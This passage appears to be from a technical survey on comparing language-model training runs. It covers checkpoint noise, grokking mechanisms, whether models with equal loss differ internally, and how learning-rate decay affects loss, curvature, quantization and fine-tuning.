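A model's scores can fluctuate even near the end of a run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on a set of science questions varied by 1.7 percentage points over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. A smaller difference between two methods could come entirely from which checkpoint the researcher used.

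In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) show that this noise can reverse a result. They tested whether 500 steps of training on artificial sequences of brackets helps a model that then trains on ordinary text. For each of 12 combinations of model size and training text, they compared models with and without this warm-up. They calculated the difference both at step 10,000 alone and as an average over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000.

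| Measure | Comparisons that changed direction | Average gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 0 of 12 | 0.54 points |
| Grammar test (BLiMP) | 6 of 12 | 1.50 points |

In one comparison, the warm-up seemed to improve grammar by 2.93 points at step 10,000, but across all six checkpoints it lowered the score by an average of 0.28 points, and only two checkpoints favoured it. Earlier work had credited the warm-up with teaching models something about grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no consistent evidence of that, although the gain on general benchmarks held up.

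An average over checkpoints covers a stretch of training, so it can differ from the last checkpoint because the model really changed. The team therefore repeated the analysis over other stretches, including one that excluded the final learning-rate decay, and five or six of the 12 grammar results still changed direction. Averaging also cannot remove differences between random seeds, because all the checkpoints come from the same run, and the team repeated only one of the 12 comparisons with other seeds.

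Glocker and colleagues used a moving average over 20 checkpoints that gives recent ones more weight. This made noisy grammar scores easier to read, but 20 checkpoints covered about 52 billion tokens, while their longest single-language run was about 85 billion tokens. A window that wide makes the smoothed curve lag behind the model's current score.

### The price of many runs and many plots

Comparing whole curves takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run lasted 7,400 steps, and testing it every 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems, required nearly 1.2 million answers. For a property such as circuit size, the researcher would have to repeat a whole analysis at every checkpoint.

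Keeping the learning rate constant can reduce the compute needed to compare whole training curves. Nezhurina and colleagues normally trained a separate model for each amount of data, so that every run could complete its learning-rate decay. With a constant learning rate, they could take all the measurements for each model size from one run, which cut the compute by 98%. The CLIP and MaMMUT curves still crossed in the same range.

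Whole curves also give researchers more freedom to choose a result afterwards. With three axes, four smoothing windows and two formulas, a researcher can draw 24 versions of the same comparison and publish the most striking one. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the axis, window and formula before seeing the results, or by reporting all the versions. For fitted curves, they can also fit the first half of each run and test the prediction on the second half, as Khatri and colleagues did, because a formula chosen only for its convenient result is likely to miss the later points.

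## Whether models with equal loss are alike inside

Matching by loss assumes that two models with equal loss are equally far along. Critics reply that loss measures only a model's predictions, and two models can make equally good predictions using different internal mechanisms. The clearest cases are small networks that learn arithmetic, because researchers have worked out exactly how some of them find their answers. The evidence from language models is thinner and mixed.

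### Two ways to learn a table of sums

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

A network can get the training sums right by memorising each answer or by learning the rule. Its training loss is close to zero either way, but only the rule works on sums it has never seen. This network memorised the answers first and learned the rule later. It soon answered every training sum correctly, yet it failed on unseen sums until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Its test accuracy then climbed to nearly 100%, a late jump known as grokking.

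To compute the rule, the network treats each number as a rotation. It rotates by a, then by b, and the score for a possible answer c depends on how close a rotation back by c comes to the starting point:

score of c ∝ sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer. For any single k, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds up the cosines for five values of k, its key frequencies, and only the correct answer scores highly on all five. Deleting everything except these frequencies from the network's outputs reduced its loss by 70%, while deleting the key frequencies left it doing no better than chance.

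Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Stores answers, doesn't yet use the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | High and flat | Builds the rule while its weights shrink |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Near zero | Drops suddenly | Sheds the stored answers |

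Checkpoints from epochs 2,000 and 9,000 have almost the same training loss, although the network has barely started forming a circuit for the rule at the first and has nearly finished at the second. Advocates of equal loss would match on test loss instead, which separates a pure memoriser from the finished network. But test loss is also flat throughout circuit formation, so it can't distinguish epoch 2,000 from epoch 9,000.

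Test loss can mislead more badly if it rises before it falls. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, saw this in a simple network that learned addition modulo 97. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers, for example, has a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. A network that has memorised its training sums may give confident wrong answers to the others, which produces a higher loss than guessing. When the rule for addition comes to determine the network's answers, the loss drops back through 4.7 towards zero. A researcher who matched two runs at a test loss of 4.7 could therefore pair an untrained network with one that has already built the rule.

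Fine-tuned language models can have a similar problem, except that their held-out loss falls before it rises. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of training language models as agents, held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs and then rose. Success on the task kept improving, and the best checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. A checkpoint from before the minimum and one from after it can therefore have equal held-out loss and very different skill.

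### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues found two measures that do put the checkpoints in order. They first read the key frequencies off the finished network. They then went back to earlier checkpoints, split each one's outputs into waves of different frequencies, and calculated the loss again in two ways:

- Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies, so it is low when the rule on its own gives good answers.
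- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and uses the training sums, so it is low when the network can still answer them from memory.

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, while restricted loss stays high. During circuit formation, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, even though the ordinary training and test losses hardly move. Epoch 9,000 therefore has a lower restricted loss and a higher excluded loss than epoch 2,000. A researcher needs both measures because excluded loss falls and then rises, so the same value can occur at two different points in training, as it can with a test loss that rises and then falls.

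Mehendale and Chopra calculated both measures for 29 transformers that learned addition modulo 97. They aligned the runs at the step where each first reached 95% test accuracy, which they call the onset. The table gives averages across the runs. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all 97 answers gives a loss of about 4.6.

| Test accuracy | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|
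| 15.7% | 2.09 | 4.8 |
| 57.7% | 0.64 | 14.7 |
| 82.4% | 0.26 | 16.6 |
| 96.9% | 0.12 | 16.2 |

All of these networks had fitted their training sums by step 250, but their onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Matching by step would do no better here than matching by training loss, because at step 10,000 the earliest network had learned the rule 3,500 steps earlier and the latest would not learn it for another 11,000.

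The main drawback of both measures is that someone has to reverse-engineer the finished network first. Networks trained from different seeds can also learn different frequencies, so the work may need repeating for each run. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and that the measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Nobody can yet calculate a restricted loss for a capability such as knowledge of chemistry in a large language model.

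### Equal training loss with smaller weights

Why would a network that already answers every training sum correctly go on to learn the rule? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the rule does the same job with smaller weights. Most recipes include weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. In effect, training minimises

prediction loss + α × ½ × (weight norm)²,

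where the weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with a small weight norm. If the rule is more efficient than memory, training can lower the total by strengthening the rule and letting the stored answers fade.

Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorises, since otherwise there would be no delay. In a simulation with two ready-made circuits, one for the rule and one for memory, test loss never fell when the rule circuit was made less efficient. When both circuits grew at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss from the start.

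The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. Each extra training sum increases the squared weight needed for memorising but not for the rule. As an invented example, if storing one answer takes 1 unit of squared weight and the rule takes 500, memorising needs less than the rule with 300 training sums and more with 1,000. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network which had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on too small a dataset. It did, and they call this ungrokking. Near the critical dataset size, where memorising and the rule need equal squared weight, they found networks whose test accuracy stopped rising partway, one of them at 83%.

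If two checkpoints have equal training loss on a task like this, the one with the smaller weight norm is therefore more likely to be using the rule. But weight norm isn't a reliable guide across tasks. Mehendale and Chopra's simple network learned the rule even without weight decay, and at their default setting its weights kept growing afterwards. That network minimised squared error, though, whereas the theory concerns the usual classification loss. Lin and Wang's *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) studied networks trained to tell whether two numbers are both odd or both even, as opposed to one of each. In those runs, the weight norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value for most of the long wait before test accuracy rose.

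### Changes after accuracy reaches 100%

If loss can't order these checkpoints, test accuracy is only a partial substitute. It identifies when grokking happens, but a network can keep changing after its accuracy reaches the maximum.

Mehendale and Chopra trained a simple network with one hidden layer of 128 units to step 100,000. It reached 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600 and 100% soon afterwards. They tracked the effective rank of its first weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the matrix has much effect. They also counted how many of the matrix's strongest directions they had to keep to preserve 99% of the test accuracy.

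| Step | Effective rank | Directions needed for accuracy | Directions needed for outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12,500 | 115.9 | 109.5 | About 122 |
| 20,000 | About 115 | 64.9 | 122.3 |
| 100,000 | 104.0 | 89.1 | 127.3 |

Two checkpoints of the same run, both at 100% test accuracy, could differ by 24 directions in how compact their solutions were. Almost all of the fall in effective rank came after the onset. Compactness also depended on the optimizer's settings. When the team continued three of the runs from step 20,000, the number of directions needed for accuracy stayed at 65 with a smaller effective learning rate and rose to 98 with a larger one.

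The drop from 110 to 65 in the middle column reflects more confident answers and not a more compact solution. The last column counts the directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values, and that number barely changed between steps 12,500 and 20,000. Over the same steps, the margin grew, which is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. With a wide margin, a researcher can delete many directions before any answer flips, even though the outputs have changed. The later fall in effective rank, however, is a real change in the weights.

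In the transformers, the narrowing was real by both measures. Three thousand steps before the onset, each of the four matrices studied needed 27 to 53 directions to preserve the outputs. At the onset they needed 11 to 17, and 3,000 steps later 9 to 14. Seven other transformers fitted all their training sums but did not grok within 25,000 steps, and their matrices stayed much wider. One matrix needed 68 to 84 directions to carry 99% of its strength, compared with about 18 in the networks that grokked. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, so the two groups differ in training settings as well as outcome. Even so, knowing that a network fits its training data perfectly does little to identify which kind it is.

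Lin and Wang ran a different test of checkpoints matched on accuracy. Partway through the long wait, they copied the model, changed the copy's weight decay for 500 epochs, then restored the original setting and continued training. They took the original and the copy when each first reached 95% test accuracy and blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions. The blends should work as well as the originals if the two checkpoints lie in the same low-loss region, and do badly if a barrier of high loss separates them.

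The parity networks often ended up with a barrier between them when the change came early in the wait, even though both had reached the same accuracy. The barrier nearly disappeared when the change came late. A barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute different things, because they could contain the same solution with the units arranged differently. Mehendale and Chopra found something similar in networks trained from different seeds. One network's output layer reached 95.8% accuracy on another's hidden activity after a rotation, but only 1.0% without it. A barrier does show that equal accuracy doesn't determine the weights, which matters for any study that compares weights directly.

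### Whether the measures give early warning

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, restricted loss started falling thousands of epochs before test loss did. This suggested that such measures could reveal progress well before test loss does, which would let a researcher match two runs by stage while their ordinary losses are flat.

Lin and Wang later adapted restricted loss to their parity task, with less encouraging results. In four runs, it stayed near chance for almost the whole wait for test loss to fall, and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Two other measures from earlier work, the distance the weights had moved and the strength of the correct pattern in the hidden layer, gave no useful warning either. Lin and Wang didn't repeat the check on modular addition, so their result doesn't contradict the original one, but it does show that restricted loss isn't always an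 early signal.

Mehendale and Chopra's results on modular addition fall in between. Restricted loss was halfway down about 2,000 steps before the onset, and excluded loss was halfway up about 1,000 steps before it. Test accuracy had already begun to rise by then, averaging 16% at 3,000 steps before the onset. They also tested a measure of how wave-like the weights are, which rises before grokking but rose just as reliably in networks that never grokked. Anyone who looked only at the runs that grokked would have mistaken it for a warning sign.

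Lin and Wang did find an earlier sign. Early in the wait before grokking, a brief change in weight decay shifted the time of grokking unpredictably. Later, a brief increase reliably brought it forward and a brief decrease delayed it, in proportion to the size of the change. On the parity task, this predictable response appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, while accuracy was still at chance. Two checkpoints can therefore look the same by accuracy, weight norm and restricted loss but react differently to further training. Detecting this sign takes far more work, though, and required more than 3,000 extra training branches for one run. Only 105 of the 1,000 runs they screened on this task showed clean grokking.

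### Language models at the lowest possible loss

Language models mostly train on each text once, while grokking networks train on the same few thousand examples repeatedly, so memorising individual answers helps language models much less. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that language models with equal loss can still differ.

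The team trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text themselves, from a random grammar, a simpler random process or an existing language model, they could calculate the lowest loss that any model could reach. They trained models until they were almost at that floor and then tested what their internal activity contained, mostly by training a simple classifier on it. They found three ways to get equal loss with unequal results:

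- Train for longer. After the loss had stopped improving, accuracy on the later task still rose.
- Use a larger model. At nearly the same loss, larger models did better by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.
- Change the training method. The team added a second objective meant to spoil the model for later tasks without raising its loss.

The table shows the third case for two tasks on the grammar-generated text. In both tasks, the classifier had to recover hidden parts of a sentence's structure. The lowest possible loss was 3.196.

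| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row uses the exact probability of every possible hidden word in place of a trained network's internal activity. A model that output these probabilities would make perfect predictions, but as internal activity they were the least useful of the three. The trained models had learned something about sentence structure that the predictions alone don't reveal.

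Liu and colleagues found that flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the weights move slightly, did track the differences. They measured it by adding up the curvature of the loss in all directions, so a lower total means a flatter model. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a total of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled one had 19.3 and 50.2%. Larger models were also flatter. The team also proved that, once a simple optimizer has reached the lowest loss, the randomness of its batches keeps moving the weights towards flatter settings. That would explain why extra training helps after the loss has stopped changing.

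The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent, not the AdamW used in the experiments, and a correlation between flatness and accuracy doesn't show that flatness causes the improvement. The spoiling objective was designed to do damage, so its result proves that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal usefulness, but not that two sensible recipes would differ as much. The team says that getting this close to the loss floor on real text would have taken more computing power than was available at the time.

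### Muon and Adam at matched loss

Many developers choose between two sensible optimizers, Adam and Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem and experiments on the features they learn, but only the theorem compares the optimizers at equal loss.

The theorem concerns a classifier with a single layer. Its classes come in groups, as golden retrievers and beagles are both dogs. Each input has a part of strength a that it shares with its group and a part of strength b that is unique to its class. A classifier can lower its loss by separating the groups or by separating the classes within a group. With n classes in a group, the balance between the two (group separation divided by class separation) is

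- √(a²n + b²) / b for Muon
- 1 + an/b for Adam.

With a = b = 1 and n = 100, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam. Adam's classifier gets much more of its low loss from distinguishing dogs from cats than Muon's does, and at the same loss it leaves a smaller gap between breeds. Ruan and colleagues prove that, with many groups and classes, Muon has the larger average margin and the higher effective rank at every matched loss. The two optimizers thus reach equal loss with different solutions, but the setting is very different from language model training. The proof assumes tiny steps and no momentum, so Adam uses only the sign of each slope.

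The experiments use real networks, including language models with 124 and 354 million parameters. Muon's models handled misspelled text better than Adam's, and after identical fine-tuning they predicted instruction data better. Averaged over the layers of the smaller language model, the effective rank of the internal activity was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. But the experiments matched the models on architecture, data and training budget, not on loss. Muon usually reaches a lower loss on the same data, so some or all of these advantages could come from a lower loss.

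The experiments are therefore consistent with the theorem but don't test it. A direct test would train a model with Muon on fewer tokens, chosen so that it finishes with the same loss as the Adam model, and repeat the measurements. This would take fairly little compute at this size. In the nearest existing result, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the loss still curved more along Adam's updates than along Muon's at equal held-out loss. That is a difference in the shape of the loss around each model, and it doesn't show whether the two optimizers produce different circuits.

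### Checkpoints from one long run

Studies of large training runs also raise doubts about whether the usual pretraining measures can identify the checkpoint that will be best after further training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, after each received the same extra training on mathematics. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3%, higher than both the one from 4.9 trillion (29.8%) and the one from the end of pretraining. More pretraining improved performance on the kind of task the models had trained for, but that improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

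*No Second Run* (2026) describes the opposite pattern. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, a model's average benchmark score stayed roughly flat. When the developers gave each checkpoint a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before testing it, scores rose by 2.39 points over the same range. Someone matching checkpoints by their scores before fine-tuning would have treated the first and last as equal.

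Neither study compares checkpoints at equal loss, so their results are stronger evidence against using pretraining scores to judge a model's potential than against using loss. The results may also have more mundane explanations. The OLMo experimenters chose the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint because it did well on a set of small tests, and scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. *No Second Run* used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, and the first set may have been less sensitive. A sensible precaution is to apply train-before-test to copies of all the checkpoints.

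### Why scaling studies still find single curves

These findings seem to conflict with the scaling studies, in which scores follow a single curve when plotted against loss. Liu and colleagues found that larger models did better at equal loss, but Du and colleagues found that they did not. Both results can be right because the studies differ in three ways.

One is how far the loss is from its minimum. The ordinary model in the table above had a loss only 0.008 above the minimum. When loss is that low, further learning can hardly reduce it, so models end up with nearly the same loss whatever else they learn. Grokking is an extreme case, in which training loss stays near zero while the network replaces one solution with another. On real text, loss is still falling when training ends, and most of what a model learns still affects it.

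The scaling studies also vary the recipe very little. Du and colleagues changed only model size and training length. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied more, but unlike the spoiling objective, none of their recipes was designed to separate loss from usefulness.

The studies also measure different things. Exam scores depend on a model's outputs, and loss summarizes those outputs, so their agreement isn't surprising. Liu and colleagues looked at internal activity, which can differ between models with the same outputs. Broad averages also hide differences on single tasks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight versions of a 150-million-parameter model. All seven with a modified recipe had lower held-out loss than the baseline and a higher average score on five benchmarks, but the version with the lowest loss didn't have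 the highest score. A gap of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two points of accuracy, and at this model size the scores on individual tasks were too noisy to support further conclusions.

When two language models are trained on the same text with ordinary recipes, equal held-out loss is decent evidence that they will score similarly on broad tests. It is much weaker evidence that they have similar circuits, equally flat solutions or the same potential for fine-tuning.

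An experiment could test how far the single curves extend. Researchers would generate text with a known minimum loss, as Liu and colleagues did, and train models on it with several optimizers, sizes and levels of weight decay. Each run would finish at a planned distance above that minimum, say 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01, and each recipe would need several random seeds. The researchers would then compare circuits, probe scores and results after identical fine-tuning. If recipes differ no more than seeds do at 0.5 but clearly differ at 0.01, then saturation causes models with equal loss to differ inside, and matching by loss is safe for models that are still improving. If recipes already differ more than seeds do at 0.5, equal loss is a poor guide to a model's internals at any stage.

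## Whether a mid-run checkpoint can stand for a finished model

Matching by loss or capability often pairs a finished model with a checkpoint from the middle of another run. If one method learns faster, the researcher picks an earlier checkpoint from its run that is no better than the slower method's final model. The final model has gone through learning-rate decay, but the earlier checkpoint has usually gone through only part of it or none. A difference between them could therefore come from decay instead of the training method. Equal-token comparisons have the same problem when the two runs have different planned lengths.

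### What decay does to loss and weights

Many runs use cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. If the rate falls from a peak η_max to zero over T steps, and we ignore the short rise at the start, the rate at step t is

η_t = ½ × η_max × (1 + cos(πt/T)).

The learning rate at every step depends on T, the planned length of the run, so two checkpoints matched by token count can be at different points in their schedules. After 40 billion tokens, a run planned for 40 billion has a learning rate of zero, while a run planned for 160 billion still has 85% of its peak rate.

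*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains why learning-rate decay lowers the loss by comparing training to travelling along a river valley with steep sides. At a high learning rate, the model moves along the valley but keeps bouncing between the sides, and decay reduces the bouncing. Suppose the loss is 2.5 + 5(w − 1)², where w is a single weight, and large updates keep moving w back and forth between 0.9 and 1.1. The loss stays at 2.55. Smaller updates let w settle at 1, and the loss drops to 2.50.

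In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, with and without learning rate decay. Final held-out loss was higher without decay than with the best decaying schedule, by 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.13 for the larger one.

A drop of that size can replace a lot of training. In the invented run A, the loss at step 18,000 is 2.71. If decay had lowered it by 0.1, a copy of run A without decay would need about 24,400 steps to reach the same loss. The two models would be matched on loss, but the one without decay would have had 36% more training, and its weights would still be fluctuating.

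Learning-rate decay also changes the size of the weights. Wen and colleagues found that, in recipes with weight decay, the weight norm rose and fell with the learning rate for every optimizer they tested. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) help explain this with a model in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*. Random updates make a weight drift away from zero, weight decay pulls it back, and the two balance at a typical size of √(η/2λ), where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter would eventually halve such weights. The adjustment takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 25,000 steps at the peak learning rate of the smallest OLMo 2 model, so a short learning-rate decay may end before the weights finish shrinking. A smaller weight norm late in a run may therefore reflect the learning-rate schedule rather than a new solution like the one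 in grokking.

Finally, learning-rate decay tends to make the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights. The reason is easiest to see for plain gradient descent. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. When h is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step lands farther from the minimum than the last. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharply curved regions that it can enter once the rate decays.

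Language models use random batches and adaptive optimizers, so the 2/η limit may not hold exactly for them. But Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, saw a similar pattern in a 160-million-parameter language model. At a constant learning rate, total curvature stayed stable, and only the most curved direction sharpened early on. As the learning rate decayed, curvature rose in all 25 directions they tracked.

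The learning rate schedule could affect curvature comparisons at equal loss, such as the one between Adam and Muon by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Adam reaches a given loss later than Muon, so on a decaying schedule its learning rate is lower at that point. A lower learning rate could raise the curvature around the model regardless of the optimizer.

### Short runs against checkpoints from a long run

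Qi and colleagues tested whether a checkpoint from a long run can replace a finished short run. They trained models on 20 and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules, and took checkpoints at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. They measured general accuracy on common-sense and science questions. Then they fine-tuned each model for one pass on 100,000 examples and tested it on the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one answer and within 16 tries.

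| Model | General accuracy | Level 1, one answer | Level 1, 16 tries | Level 2, one answer | Level 2, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, finished | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, from the long run | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, finished | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, from the long run | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

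Each pair would count as a close match by general accuracy. But after fine-tuning, the finished 40-billion-token model solved nearly twice as many of the easiest problems within 16 tries as the checkpoint from the long run.

Qi and colleagues attribute the unfinished models' lower scores to the missing part of the schedule, so they used only final checkpoints when comparing model sizes. The finished models did better on all eight maths measurements, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the models were small and every score for a single answer was below 4%. The checkpoint at 40 billion tokens also did worse than the one at 20 billion on three of the four maths measures. Incomplete decay doesn't explain that drop, because the later checkpoint was further through the same schedule. Chance may therefore account for part of the gap between finished and unfinished models too.

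### Optimizer rankings that flip during decay

The run that is ahead partway through training may not be ahead at the end, even when both runs are compared at the same number of tokens. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, and tested a smaller selection at 1.2 billion. They trained on one to eight times the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter, with a few longer runs.

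They tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time. In the first round, they kept a change only if it lowered held-out loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change did. In later rounds, they retuned only the settings whose best values changed with scale, and for the largest models they predicted those values from smaller models.

To calculate a speed-up, they fitted the usual curve, a constant plus a term that shrinks as data increases, to AdamW's final losses at several data budgets. They used it to find how much data AdamW would need to reach another optimizer's final loss, then divided that by the data the other optimizer had used. This compares the optimizers at equal loss, but uses only losses from the end of a run.

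The best speed-up over AdamW was 1.4x for the smallest models and only about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed speed-ups of up to 2x, partly because they compared new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely used AdamW recipe made it twice as fast. At 1.2 billion parameters and 193 billion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on ten benchmarks, averaging 66.98% to AdamW's 67.15%.

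The speed-up shrinks because of model size, not decay, but it still shows how small the differences between well-tuned optimizers can be. On the curve of the invented run A, a speed-up of 1.1 at step 36,000 corresponds to a loss difference of only about 0.02. This is several times smaller than the 0.07 to 0.13 by which decay lowered the loss in Yano and colleagues' models, so decay can reverse the order of two optimizers if it helps one slightly more than the other.

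Wen and colleagues saw optimizers' loss curves cross during learning-rate decay, some more than once, so they recommend judging optimizers only by their final checkpoints. *Survey of Optimizers* suggests that one optimizer may lead while the learning rate is high because it tolerates large updates, whereas another gains more from late decay.

The final checkpoint establishes the ranking only for that budget. Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times the recommended amount of data, but Soap and Kron, which also work on whole matrices, overtook it at eight times. The order can also change early in a run. In the *ZEMA* study, AdamW was far ahead after 0.26 billion tokens, but the new optimizer had overtaken it by about 1.1 billion and stayed ahead until the run ended at 3.2 billion.

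### Damage from low-precision storage

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The rounding raises the loss, and the usual measure of the damage is

quantization error = (loss after quantization / loss before) − 1.

Two studies from 2024 found that quantization error grows with the amount of training data, which suggested that quantization would become less useful as developers trained models for longer. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the learning-rate schedule caused most of this growth.

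They measured quantization error at checkpoints of several open models. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. Its error rose quickly at first, stayed roughly level until the learning rate began to decay, and then jumped. In the OLMo 2 models, the error grew slowly during a cosine decay and sharply during the steeper decay that followed.

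The team then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate, copied it at six points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, and decayed the learning rate of each copy. The finished copies had similar quantization errors despite the tenfold range in training data. When the team repeated one of the earlier studies with its original cosine schedule, the error again rose with the amount of data. It rose more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model, and not at all in one with 160 million, when they used a constant rate and a final decay instead. The apparent effect of training length was therefore largely an effect of schedule, although length still made some difference in the smaller model.

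Suppose a researcher matches a finished AdamW model by loss to a mid-run Muon checkpoint. Given these results, the Muon checkpoint may well degrade less when quantized, even if the choice of optimizer makes no difference.

Differences in learning rate can still affect the comparison after both runs finish. In another experiment by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, runs with peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses, but the run with the higher peak degraded less under quantization.

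### Whether longer training makes models harder to fine-tune

A similar dispute concerns fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of the billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout training. But after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did roughly as well as the one from 1.5 trillion. The larger OLMo-7B did not decline in this way up to 3 trillion tokens.

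All of the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues acknowledged this and ran a controlled experiment. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own cosine decay of the learning rate to zero. When they used the same fine-tuning learning rate for every model, fine-tuning still worsened predictions of ordinary web text more in the models trained longer. When they chose the best rate for each model and task, longer training still eventually led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of six tasks.

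This experiment makes the final learning rate equal but doesn't fully separate the effect of training length from that of the schedule. A cosine schedule stretched over 128 billion tokens spends 32 times as many steps at low learning rates as one over 4 billion. If low-rate training makes a model fragile, the longer run also gets more of that training.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, which both trained at a constant learning rate for most of their runs. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. In both models, this sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to decay. In SmolLM3, the amount the model forgot during fine-tuning also jumped at that point. They conclude that decay drives the damage more than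 the number of tokens alone, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports this with experiments that vary the learning-rate schedule. Models with a higher peak learning rate or a shorter decay kept more of their old abilities for a given amount of new learning, even when their pretraining loss was worse.

Training length can also have effects that learning-rate decay doesn't explain. Nakatsuka and Kubo discarded OLMo 2's embedding table, which holds the list of numbers that represents each token, and trained a new one while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Among checkpoints from 100,000 to 300,000 steps of pretraining, later ones relearned the table more slowly, although the pretraining learning rate fell by less than 4% over that stretch.

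Nakatsuka and Kubo traced the slowdown to OLMo 2's recipe, which exempts the embedding table from weight decay. The table's values had more than doubled between steps 40,000 and 300,000, so the same learning rate changed a new table of that size proportionally less. The layers above had also adapted to the patterns in the old table. When they scaled the learning rate to the table and built the new table from shuffled rows of the old one, the older checkpoints learned faster than the younger ones. Giving every checkpoint the same fine-tuning settings can therefore make a model look worse at learning when the settings suit it less well.

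Fine-tuning settings may also help explain why Yano and colleagues got the opposite result to Qi and colleagues. The Yano team's undecayed models were worse than the best decayed ones before supervised fine-tuning but better after it, by an average of 0.3 points at 1 billion parameters and 1.1 at 8 billion. The team searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model, which matters because a more fragile model may need a lower one. They also tested instruction following, exam questions and truthfulness, while Qi and colleagues tested maths.

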